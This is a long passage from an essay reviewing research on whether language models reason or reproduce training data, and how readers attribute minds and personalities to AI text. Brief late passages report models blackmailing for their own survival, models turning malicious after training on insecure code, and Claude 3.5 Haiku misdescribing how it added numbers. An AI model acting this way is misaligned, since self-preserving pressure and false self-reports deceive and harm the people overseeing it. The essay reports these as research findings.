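Here *p* is the probability that the model correctly answers version *j* of question *i*, and *u* represents how easy that question is. *V* is 0 for the original and 1 for a new version, so a negative β₁ means the new versions are harder. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. For five of these, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, some of which asked for a short program. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining cases. An effect that misses statistical significance may still be real, but these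 results don't support a claim about language models in general.

Długosz and colleagues didn't retest the much larger drops from irrelevant clauses, which chance can't explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, suggests that many of the clauses weren't clearly irrelevant. The original set had never been public, so the post's researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 945 problems, and these lowered accuracy by almost as much as the originals had. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 judge which clauses were truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One rejected clause said that three of a basketball player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three. On the remaining 117 problems, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points for GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. The researchers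 used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study came out, so progress since 2024 can't explain why its accuracy barely fell.

However, the filter may have removed unambiguous clauses too. If the same clauses mislead GPT-5.5 and other models, GPT-5.5 will reject those clauses and keep the ones that models handle easily. Claude Opus, a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop disappeared there too, but Opus may share the same weakness. Ambiguity also doesn't explain some of the original mistakes well. For example, when a question gave current prices, asked what Liam should pay now, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, o1-preview used last year's prices.

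The order of premises is more relevant to argument. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which reordering the premises lowered accuracy by over 30%. Its own tests used the same 100 problems as *GSM-Symbolic*. Changing the wording or format had little effect on the stronger models, and distracting context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini.

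### The same puzzle with more pieces

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose rules stay the same at every size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. Someone who understands the method for five disks can apply it to ten.

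Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of room to write more. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

The best evidence for the reproduction view came from comparing two puzzles. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude made more than 100 correct moves on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but only about four on River Crossing with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

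Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected to the design of the tests. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so the solution for 13 disks needs over 80,000 tokens, but Claude could write only 64,000. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues marked models as failing these puzzles. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, their accuracy was very high, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures.

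Lawsen was clearly right about the impossible puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues left them out of a revised version of their paper, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. Output limits explain less, because an eight-disk puzzle needs only about 2,550 tokens and the models typically made their first mistake about 40 moves in. The program is weak evidence of reasoning because, as Shojaee and colleagues note, standard solutions are probably in the training data.

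Another possible explanation is that small slips add up. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, it completes *T* moves with probability

$$P = p^{T}$$

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. A sudden collapse in accuracy could therefore occur even if the model used the same general method at every size and made occasional mistakes. But a constant error rate doesn't quite fit the results. Claude solved five-disk puzzles nearly every time and made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, yet it went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

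Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position, so that it didn't have to write long answers. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length can't fully explain the failures.

On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, the same model succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because a boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, so every actor always has their own agent present. Gemini had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. It had little trouble with a boat for two, although the models in the original study had mostly failed with three pairs and a boat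 of that size. So Gemini could repeat a routine for almost 200 moves, but it was much less reliable on shorter puzzles that required a search.

### Two operations on a string of letters

Researchers rarely know which problems are unfamiliar to a commercial model, because they can't see its training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this by training small models from scratch on an invented task. Each problem consists of a string of letters and two operations to apply in turn. One operation replaces every letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. The model writes the intermediate string and then the answer.

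The models solved every problem whose sequence of operations appeared in the training data. In one experiment, the researchers trained the models on three of the four possible sequences and tested them on the fourth, which applies the second operation twice. Only 0.01% of the solutions were completely correct. The models wrote the reasoning steps correctly but gave the wrong answer.

The opposite happened when the models trained on the two different operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. They got every reasoning step wrong but every answer right, because the operations give the same result in either order (ABCD becomes OPQN). Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

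They support this with a theorem about how far a model's error can rise when the test problems differ from the training problems:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

*R* is the average error, *B* the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the two sets of problems differ. The last term becomes small when the number of training examples *n* is large, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. When Δ is 0.5 or more, the middle term is at least *B*, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible error. Δ is 1 for a sequence that never occurs in training. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit and doesn't show that the error will be large, the evidence against generalisation has to come from the experiments.

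The models in those experiments saw only two operations and at most three ways to combine them, so their training did little to teach them that operations can combine freely. With further training, the models quickly learned to handle the missing sequence, even when examples of it made up only 0.015% of the new data. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that models need similar patterns in their training data. But it could also mean that the models had already learned most of what the new sequence required.

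Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of task, and both did worse as the test problems became less like the training examples. They acknowledge that strings of letters lack the richness of natural language. Pan and colleagues report a similar result in a more familiar setting, Blocksworld, where Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that worked solutions in the prompt helped models only when those solutions closely resembled the test problem. The benefit faded as the test problems became more complex than the examples.

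### What current models can solve

All these failures, apart from those in the reruns, involve models from 2025 or earlier. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, missing one. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had changed the problems in between. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the models' earlier failures may therefore have been caused by faulty problems, as with the impossible river crossings.

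ARC-AGI-3 is unfamiliar in a different way, because a model has to work out the rules of small interactive environments by acting in them. People can solve all of them, but the best model scored only 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The Foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. The difference suggests that many of Astra's failures with the Standard harness came from losing track of earlier observations, not from drawing the wrong conclusions from them.

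In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the premises, however the model produced the proof. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. OpenAI warns that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. Until mathematicians have checked these results, they are much weaker evidence against the reproduction view, because if that view is correct, we would expect a model to write proofs that look right but aren't.

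Models have done less well at research that no software can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from papers for the leading machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases with models older than Astra can't establish a general limit. But this kind of research resembles everyday argument more than a proof does, because the agents had to judge which evidence mattered and how strongly it supported a conclusion.

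### New solutions from familiar steps

A model can't have copied a whole solution that didn't exist when its training ended, so success on new problems rules out the simplest version of the reproduction view, in which the model looks up a stored answer. The model could still be using a bag of heuristics, because a new argument can consist entirely of familiar steps. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 kinds of inference and a proof needs five of them in a row. There are 1,000<sup>5</sup>, or a million billion, possible sequences, and the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

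A model might find the right sequence of steps by using a general mechanism for working out what follows, by using narrow rules that each suggest a likely next step, or by writing many attempts and discarding the ones that fail. All three methods could produce the same proof, and Lean would accept it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tend towards the third explanation when they describe reasoning models as searchers that reinforcement learning has tuned. To find out which method a model used, researchers would have to intervene in its activations during the proof, as they did when they replaced 21 and 42 with 63 in the middle of a sum. They can also look at the model's training data.

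### Documents that show a procedure

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if a particular document had counted slightly more in its training. Ruis and colleagues (2024) used them on two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of the models' pretraining text. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, many of the most influential documents showed how to solve a similar problem, for instance with a formula or code, but the answers usually weren't in them. The same document often influenced the models' answers to many problems of one type.

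This suggests that the models learned procedures from worked examples and applied them to new numbers. It is evidence that the models weren't copying answers, but the examples could have taught them either a general method or rules of thumb that work for one type of problem. Influence functions are also only approximate, and documents outside the sample may have mattered more.

### From memorised examples to a general circuit

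Small models show more clearly how a model can learn a procedure from examples, through the delayed transition known as grokking. According to Pan and colleagues, Ye and colleagues (2025) divide this transition into three stages. The model first memorises its training examples quickly. After a delay, it can answer new questions of the same kind. Last and most slowly, it learns to answer questions from outside the training distribution, though the second of two steps remains difficult there.

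Ye and colleagues used patching to locate the intermediate entity, which would be Texas in the Dallas example. As the model began to generalise, its representations of each intermediate entity clustered in the middle layers. Different questions with Texas as the intermediate entity would then produce similar activations in those layers, and later layers could process them the same way.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues (2024), the ratio of combined to basic facts, usually called the ratio of inferred to atomic facts, affected how soon grokking occurred. An atomic fact is a single link, such as "the *Kestrel* sails from Port Ash" or "Port Ash is in Norland". An inferred fact combines two atomic facts, as in "the *Kestrel* sails from Norland".

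An example with invented numbers shows why the ratio of inferred to atomic facts might matter. Suppose 1,000 ships, ports, countries and other entities each have ten atomic facts linking them to others in the group. This makes 10,000 atomic facts and 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 possible inferred facts. A model that combines two facts has to look up the first in a lower layer and the second in a higher one, so it may need two copies of every atomic fact.

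| Inferred facts in the training text | Ratio to atomic facts | Associations needed to memorise everything | Associations needed to combine facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| 80,000 | 8 | 90,000 | 20,000 |

Memorising takes less capacity than combining at the lower ratio and more at the higher one. By this rough count, the two take equal capacity at a ratio of 1, though the threshold in a real network would depend on many other things. The need for a second copy could also explain the difficulty with the second step, because the higher layers may have no copy of a fact that training never uses as a second step.

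According to Pan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models learned to reason sooner if they started with smaller weights and were trained with stronger weight decay, because both push a network towards simple rules. The type of training examples can also matter. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that when the context contained distracting facts, pretrained models guessed a plausible answer. After fine-tuning, the models abruptly switched to looking up the intermediate entity and then the answer.

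It is uncertain whether large models go through the same change during pretraining. Abramov and colleagues found that natural text often has too few inferred facts, and they raised the ratio above the threshold by adding synthetic ones. But the ratio is hard to measure in a large model's training text, where the same fact appears in many wordings and an inferred fact may appear without the atomic facts behind it. Small models in these experiments also keep training on the same examples long after memorising them, whereas a large model typically sees most documents only a few times.

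Li and colleagues found that the shift from memorised examples to a general circuit came at different times for different subjects. A large model might therefore have a general circuit for geography while it still relies on memorised examples for harbour regulations. A high score in mathematics would then be little evidence of how the model argues that a delivery will be late.

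## How readers infer intention and personality from text

Readers of the port argument can't see whether a general circuit, a bag of heuristics or a memorised passage produced it. Most will still read it as written by someone who wants them to expect a late delivery. Until recently, nearly all the prose people read had a human author, and working out what an author is trying to convey is a large part of understanding it.

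### Meaning as a recognised intention

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of this process in *Meaning* (1957). He distinguished two uses of the verb "mean" and wanted to define the second. In the first, spots can mean measles, but only because they occur with the disease; nobody means anything by them. In the second, a bus conductor who rings the bell three times means that the bus is full, though he could be mistaken about that.

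Suppose the harbour master tells a driver that the bridge is closed. On Grice's account, she means it if she has three intentions:

1. She intends the driver to believe that the bridge is closed.
2. She intends him to recognise that she intends this.
3. She intends his recognition to be part of his reason for believing it.

Grice showed with examples why he needed all three intentions. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to suspect that man but hides this intention, so he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief. Herod, who presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he wants this. But the head would convince her whatever Herod intended, so the third intention is missing. The driver, by contrast, hasn't seen the bridge and believes it's closed because the harbour master evidently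 wants him to believe it and he takes her to be honest and well informed.

A reader has more to infer when the text is an argument. If the harbour master goes on to mention the tide, the reader assumes she had a reason and infers that she mentioned it because one road floods. He may then conclude that no road is open at noon. She never stated this intermediate conclusion, but he will assume she had it in mind. A reader of a model's text can make the same assumption, and so credit the model with a step that only the reader took.

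### Words without a writer

In *Against Theory* (1982), the literary theorists Knapp and Michaels imagine a walker who finds a stanza by Wordsworth written in the sand. A wave washes up and, as it retreats, leaves the next stanza below. The walker can suppose that some agent is responsible, perhaps a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or that the marks are an accident. Knapp and Michaels argue that if the marks are an accident, they only resemble words, because the meaning of a text is simply what its author intended. According to *What if?*, a reply to a later essay by Michaels, he has repeated versions of this claim in almost everything he has written since.

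The philosopher John Searle objected in 1994 that they had confused what a speaker means with what a sentence means. The conventions of English give a sentence its meaning, whatever made the marks. This objection is especially strong for arguments. If waves wrote the port argument in the sand, nobody would have meant it, but its premises would still support its conclusion. The walker would have no reason to believe the premises, though, since how a wave moves doesn't depend on whether a bridge is closed.

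A wave that left a stanza in the sand would do so by chance, whereas a language model writes meaningful sentences reliably, because it was trained to predict sentences that people intended. Classifying text as either authored or accidental leaves out text that a system produces regularly without intending anything, which is how many sceptics describe the output of language models.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" explains why a language model's text can seem to have an author. When two people talk, each keeps track of what the other knows and is trying to do, and interprets the words accordingly. People do the same when they read, even if no person wrote the text. In Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, A does this when an octopus answers her messages in place of the person she was writing to. Bender and colleagues therefore attribute the coherence of a model's text to the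 reader.

This is only partly right. The driver does supply the missing step, but he can do so only because the sentences about the bridge, the road and the tide fit together. If the harbour master had mentioned the price of fish instead of the tide, the driver would have had much more trouble inferring that the delivery would be late. And when software verifies a model's mathematical proof, the steps fit together without any help from a reader. The claim is more convincing about intention. Readers can easily assume that somebody meant the sentences to fit together, but nothing in the sentences confirms it.

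### ELIZA and the detection of agents

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, one of the first chatbots. Its DOCTOR script imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed and turning the user's words into replies. Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", a warning that Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) quote in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*.

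Flux's *Thousands of people think chatbots are alive* reprints Weizenbaum's later account of how people reacted to his program ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording people's conversations, they accused him of spying. Weizenbaum saw "delusional thinking" in such reactions, but wanting privacy doesn't show that people thought the program understood them, since people also keep diaries private. ELIZA does show that feeling understood is poor evidence of understanding, because the program had no representation of anybody's troubles.

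One explanation of such reactions is that evolution made people quick to detect agents. Suppose that a rustle in the grass comes from a lion with probability *p*, that ignoring a lion costs *L*, and that running away costs *F*. Running is worthwhile whenever

$$pL > F$$

If being caught by a lion is a thousand times as bad as running away, it makes sense to run from any rustle with more than a one in a thousand chance of being a lion, even though nearly all of those alarms will be false. Reinecke's *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* describes a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people watched a short film of moving shapes and wrote down what they saw. Only one person described the film in purely geometric terms. The others wrote about fighting, chasing and trying to escape.

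Expectations also matter. Reinecke and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment in which people walked through a forest looking for other beings. They were told that the chance of meeting one was either 5% or 95%, though the forest was always empty. People had more false sightings in mist than in clear conditions, but what they had been told to expect mattered most. Reinecke and colleagues suspect that something similar happened to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Lemoine had told the model he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and then asked whether that was true.

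The lion explanation applies to any ambiguous sign of life, but language seems to be a special cue. In one study, an adult talked to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped in reply. Infants of 12 to 13 months then followed the box's "gaze" when it turned, as they do with people but not with inanimate objects. Across several such studies, conversation was a better cue than a familiar body shape. This would fit the informal observation in *Thousands of people think chatbots are alive* that many users believe a chatbot is conscious but hardly anyone believes an image generator is, even though the two use similar technology.

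### Agency and experience

In 2007, Gray and colleagues showed people descriptions of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked about their mental abilities. The answers varied along two dimensions. Agency is how far a character can make plans and carry them out, and experience is how far it can have sensations and feelings. People rated the robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, but its experience about level with a dead person's. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* suggests that this gap arises because people build machines to compute and carry out tasks, but think machines can't feel.

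Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, extended this to 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. In the study, 975 people in the United States each saw 13 of these, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and rated them from 0 to 100. Besides agency and experience, they rated moral agency (how far something can do right or wrong) and moral patiency (how far others can treat it rightly or wrongly).

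| Quality | Lowest of all | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4 | Jennie, a robot puppy, 22 | Cicero, which plays the strategy game Diplomacy, 39 | 94 |
| Experience | Plate, 4 | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, 5 | Jennie, 17 | 97 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9 | Roomba, 23 | Tesla's self-driving car, 55 | 94 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 12 | Roomba, 18 | Jennie, 36 | 95 |

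Participants rated ChatGPT about equal to a rock in its capacity for pleasure and pain, but about equal to a cat in moral agency. They rated all the AI systems below an ant in agency.

Other surveys seem to contradict this. In Stone's *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025), 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants and animals for "Thinking". In a study that Reinecke cites, 67% of people attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT, while a national survey cited by Ladak and colleagues found that only 10% believed it was sentient. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the surveys asked. Ladak and colleagues measured agency by asking about self-control and working towards goals, and someone can think ChatGPT reasons better than an ant but has fewer goals of its own. Similarly, someone who slightly suspects that ChatGPT is conscious belongs to the 67%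 but may answer no when asked whether it's sentient.

These ratings also show what people think of a kind of machine rather than how they react to its writing, because nobody in the study by Ladak and colleagues had to read anything ChatGPT wrote.

### What exposure and description change

Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026), in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, ran four experiments with models such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Some participants read short examples of the models' replies, and others chatted with a model. One of the researchers reports in a column, QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), that even brief exposure raised people's ratings of the models' agency and, in some of the experiments, of their experience.

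Selected examples sometimes raised the ratings more than live conversation did. The column suggests this is because many people asked the chatbot plain factual questions, as they would a search engine, whereas the examples included humour and unusual reasoning. If so, a polished argument that someone has selected and shared may make a model seem to have more of a mind than it does in everyday use. In related experiments for Jacobs's thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, lonelier people attributed more experience to models but not more agency, an effect that depended on how much they had used models before.

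Longer contact with a chatbot doesn't necessarily make it seem much more lifelike or humanlike. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, 52 people rated a chatbot after several days of friendly conversation with it and after a period of keeping a journal instead. Their average rating of how lifelike it seemed was 3.28 after the conversations and 3.00 after the journal. The difference in how humanlike it seemed (3.20 and 2.98) wasn't statistically significant.

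What people hear about models can also affect how much of a mind they see in them. In 2025, Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, showed short videos to people without expertise in AI, then asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how capable models were of 40 things, including reasoning, having intentions and having a personality. The average rating was 2.89 among people who saw no video, 3.37 among those who saw one that presented models as companions, and 2.80 among those who saw one explaining that models predict the next word. The explanation therefore hardly reduced what people attributed to models. Stone found no effect from news stories that used humanlike or computational metaphors, but a choice of metaphor is a much weaker intervention than a video that compares talking to a model with talking to a close friend.

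### Reading a personality, and spotting a machine

Readers infer specific personality traits from text, as well as a mind in general. Sophie Körner and colleagues in Mainz gave personality questionnaires to 70 people and seven chatbots, then had them write short self-descriptions in German. Ten people and six chatbots read the descriptions, rated the writers' personalities and guessed which writers were human. According to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026), the chatbots described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people did. The human judges could identify traits such as openness and conscientiousness from a few paragraphs of a chatbot's text, but were bad at identifying narcissism.

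A reader's impression of a chatbot's personality isn't arbitrary, because it can match what the chatbot writes elsewhere. However, the chatbot's questionnaire answers and self-description are both text it produced about itself. Agreement between them shows that the chatbot presents a consistent persona, but not whether anything in the network corresponds to the traits.

The human judges knew that some of the writers were chatbots, and they identified the source correctly about 83% of the time. They noticed that the chatbots' texts were longer, more stilted and more technical. When the researchers matched the texts for length, the judges did worse.

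An earlier study, *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), found no such ability. In six experiments, 4,600 people tried to tell which dating, job and Airbnb host profiles came from a model. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and neither payment nor immediate feedback improved their accuracy. Jakesch and colleagues used older models than those in Mainz, but fine-tuned them on thousands of real profiles, so the output had the length and manner of human profiles. The chatbots in Mainz presumably wrote in their usual style, which is easier to recognise.

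The judges in the 2022 study tended to agree with one another, so they weren't guessing at random. If the signs they agreed on had been reliable, they would have been right 62% to 66% of the time. Jakesch and colleagues therefore compared the cues that made people suspect a model with the cues that actually distinguished the models' profiles. The table shows how much each cue raised or lowered the odds.

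| Cue in the profile | Odds that readers thought a model wrote it | Odds that a model did write it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | +11% | +23% |
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical mistakes | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | No clear difference |
| Words about family | −9% | No clear difference |

People tended to take "I" and "my family" as signs of a human writer, though a model can write these words as easily as any others. Jakesch and colleagues used these mistaken cues to select the model-written profiles that seemed most human. Readers judged those profiles human 66% of the time, compared with 52% for profiles that people had written.

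### The same words under a different label

Readers may respond to a text differently because of its wording or because of who they think wrote it. To separate the two, let *R*(*s*, *b*) be the average rating of text from source *s* when readers believe that it comes from source *b*. Then

$$\text{effect of belief} = R(\text{AI}, \text{AI}) - R(\text{AI}, \text{human})$$

$$\text{effect of text} = R(\text{AI}, \text{human}) - R(\text{human}, \text{human})$$

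A University of Michigan study, described by one of its researchers in The Conversation, tested how readers' beliefs about who wrote a message affect their view of the sender. Jiaqi Zhu and a colleague showed more than 1,300 Americans AI-written messages, such as an emailed apology. They told one group that a person had written the messages, another that an AI had, a third that it could be either, and a fourth nothing. People who knew that an AI had written a message tended to call the sender lazy and insincere, whereas those who believed that a person had written the same words found the sender genuine and thoughtful.

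People who were told nothing judged the sender as favourably as those who believed a person had written the message. Even people who used AI at least every other day assumed by default that the writer was human. But readers in this study were judging the sender, not the model. Calling someone "lazy" criticises them for letting a machine write an apology, and gives little evidence of whether readers saw the machine as an author.

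Another group of researchers varied both who wrote the text and who participants believed had written it, as the Greek news site Flash reports in *Τα chatbots «δένονται» περισσότερο με τους ανθρώπους*. Young adults got to know a stranger by typing answers to set questions. At first they all believed that the stranger was human, but for half of them it was an AI. They felt equally close to either when discussing superficial subjects, but closer to the AI when discussing personal ones, possibly because it wrote more about emotions and private thoughts. In the next stage, the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person and others that they were talking to an AI, regardless of which was true. Those who thought they were talking to an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to the stranger than the others did, but still closer than at the start.

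Both the wording and the label therefore matter. Their effects are harder to separate in a conversation than in an email, because people who believe they are talking to a machine write less, which also changes the replies they get.

Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, predicts that people's tendency to see a mind in a system will follow the signals it gives, such as fluent and responsive language, whatever they believe about it. She argues that throughout human evolution, only living bodies with something to lose produced these signals. The effect of the labels counts against full independence from belief, but the closeness that remained under the AI label supports a weaker version of her prediction. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* describes how both could happen. People may automatically treat a chatbot as having a mind while sincerely denying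 that it has one, so a survey of only their considered opinions would miss part of the reaction.

### Trust and the appearance of deliberation

The two dimensions of mind perception, experience and agency, affect behaviour differently. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, people played games with bots for money. They were more generous to a bot described as more capable of feeling, and trusted a bot more when it was described as more capable of planning and acting. In an experiment reported in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), people's beliefs about a model's mental states also predicted their trust in its advice. According to Macrine's summary, these predictions differed from those based on the model's perceived intelligence alone. A reader who feels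 that an argument comes from somebody therefore won't necessarily trust it more.

A chain of thought could raise trust by making a model seem to deliberate. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, people read short scenarios about reasoning and consistently rated deliberation above intuition. The preference was strongest when they had no information about accuracy, but it remained when they knew accuracy was high or low. Readers may give similar credit to a model that lists its premises, raises a doubt and starts again, even if the answer is wrong. This is an extrapolation, since participants rated descriptions of thinking, not a model's own steps. If it holds, visible reasoning would persuade readers partly by its form, regardless of how much the steps contributed to the answer.

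### Where the assumption of an author helps

Reading a model's text as if somebody intended it is often useful, even for people who doubt that anybody did. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, point out that we don't observe other people's mental states directly either. We attribute them because this lets us predict behaviour without knowing the mechanism. If a model has argued that a delivery will be late and the user objects that the driver is fast, the model will probably defend its conclusion. A reader can predict this by thinking "it is trying to convince me", which takes far less effort than using an attribution graph. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats this everyday practice as a defeasible reason to say that models have beliefs and desires, as long as these words carry no heavy metaphysical commitments. It recommends more caution about consciousness.

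Inferring intentions from a model's text works best for predicting what the model will write next, because its training text is full of people who intended what they wrote and whose sentences follow from one another as a result. It is a much less reliable way to tell why the model wrote something. For example, the blackmailing models' sentences about survival would probably mislead a reader, as would Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added numbers by carrying the one.

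The assumption also misleads readers about what else a model can do. Someone who solves Blocksworld and explains each move can normally still solve it after the actions are renamed. A reader would expect the same of GPT-4.1, but it usually failed with the renamed actions. A person who argues sincerely for a conclusion also usually won't argue for the opposite one an hour later, but a model that samples its words at random may do so on the next attempt.

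As Grice's third condition requires, the driver believed the harbour master partly because he recognised her intention to inform him. If it's uncertain whether a model has such intentions, it's safer for a reader to treat its text more as a doctor treats spots, by asking how often similar text has turned out to be right. He can also test a particular argument by changing a premise. If he tells the model that the bridge has reopened and the model still predicts a late delivery, the closed bridge probably didn't lead to that conclusion.

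## The model's counterpart to the author readers infer

A reader who senses an author behind the port argument usually credits that author with a personality, a point of view and a wish to inform. Researchers have looked inside language models for a counterpart to each. The author could be the network or a character the network portrays, or there may be no author, and what would count as a counterpart depends on which of these is true.

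### Who the author could be

Bender and colleagues think that nobody means the text a language model produces, and that no representation of the reader's state of mind guides it. Their view allows for directions in the activations that control tone or topic, with effects on the text that readers mistake for signs of a person. It would be hard to maintain if a model represented what its reader believes and chose its sentences to change those beliefs.

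The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding test for beliefs and desires. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. When playing against a chess computer, for example, it helps to assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are. For Dennett, if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour this way, then it has beliefs and desires, and there is no further question of whether it really has them. Researchers wouldn't need to find a separate component in the network corresponding to the wish to inform the driver. But the predictions would have to stay reliable when the wording and situation change, and a single settled intention doesn't fit well with a model that argues for a conclusion in one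 run and against it in the next.

Other writers treat the author as a character. The forum essay "Simulators" (2022), by a writer called janus, compared a model trained on prediction to a simulator that can run many characters without being any of them. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described chatbots as playing a role. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate the idea with a story that a Claude base model (one with only pretraining) helped to write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, and David, who secretly wants it himself, gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that a model has to represent what both characters want to be able to continue such a story. The model doesn't need to want anything itself, just as a novelist doesn't need to share her villain's aims.

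Marks and colleagues at Anthropic also claim that post-training, which turns a base model into a chatbot, refines one character from the repertoire, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves. *llms roleplay characters*, a forum post, criticizes most developers for specifying only that the Assistant should be cheerful, helpful and harmless to the company's reputation. According to the post, the base model fills in the rest of the character from those traits, and the result always talks like customer service.

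The best evidence for persona selection comes from models that change broadly after training on a narrow task. Models trained to put security flaws into simple programs also start to express a wish to harm people. This broader change doesn't occur if the training prompts ask for insecure code. The code is essentially the same in both cases, but only unrequested flaws suggest a malicious author. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls the broader change and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

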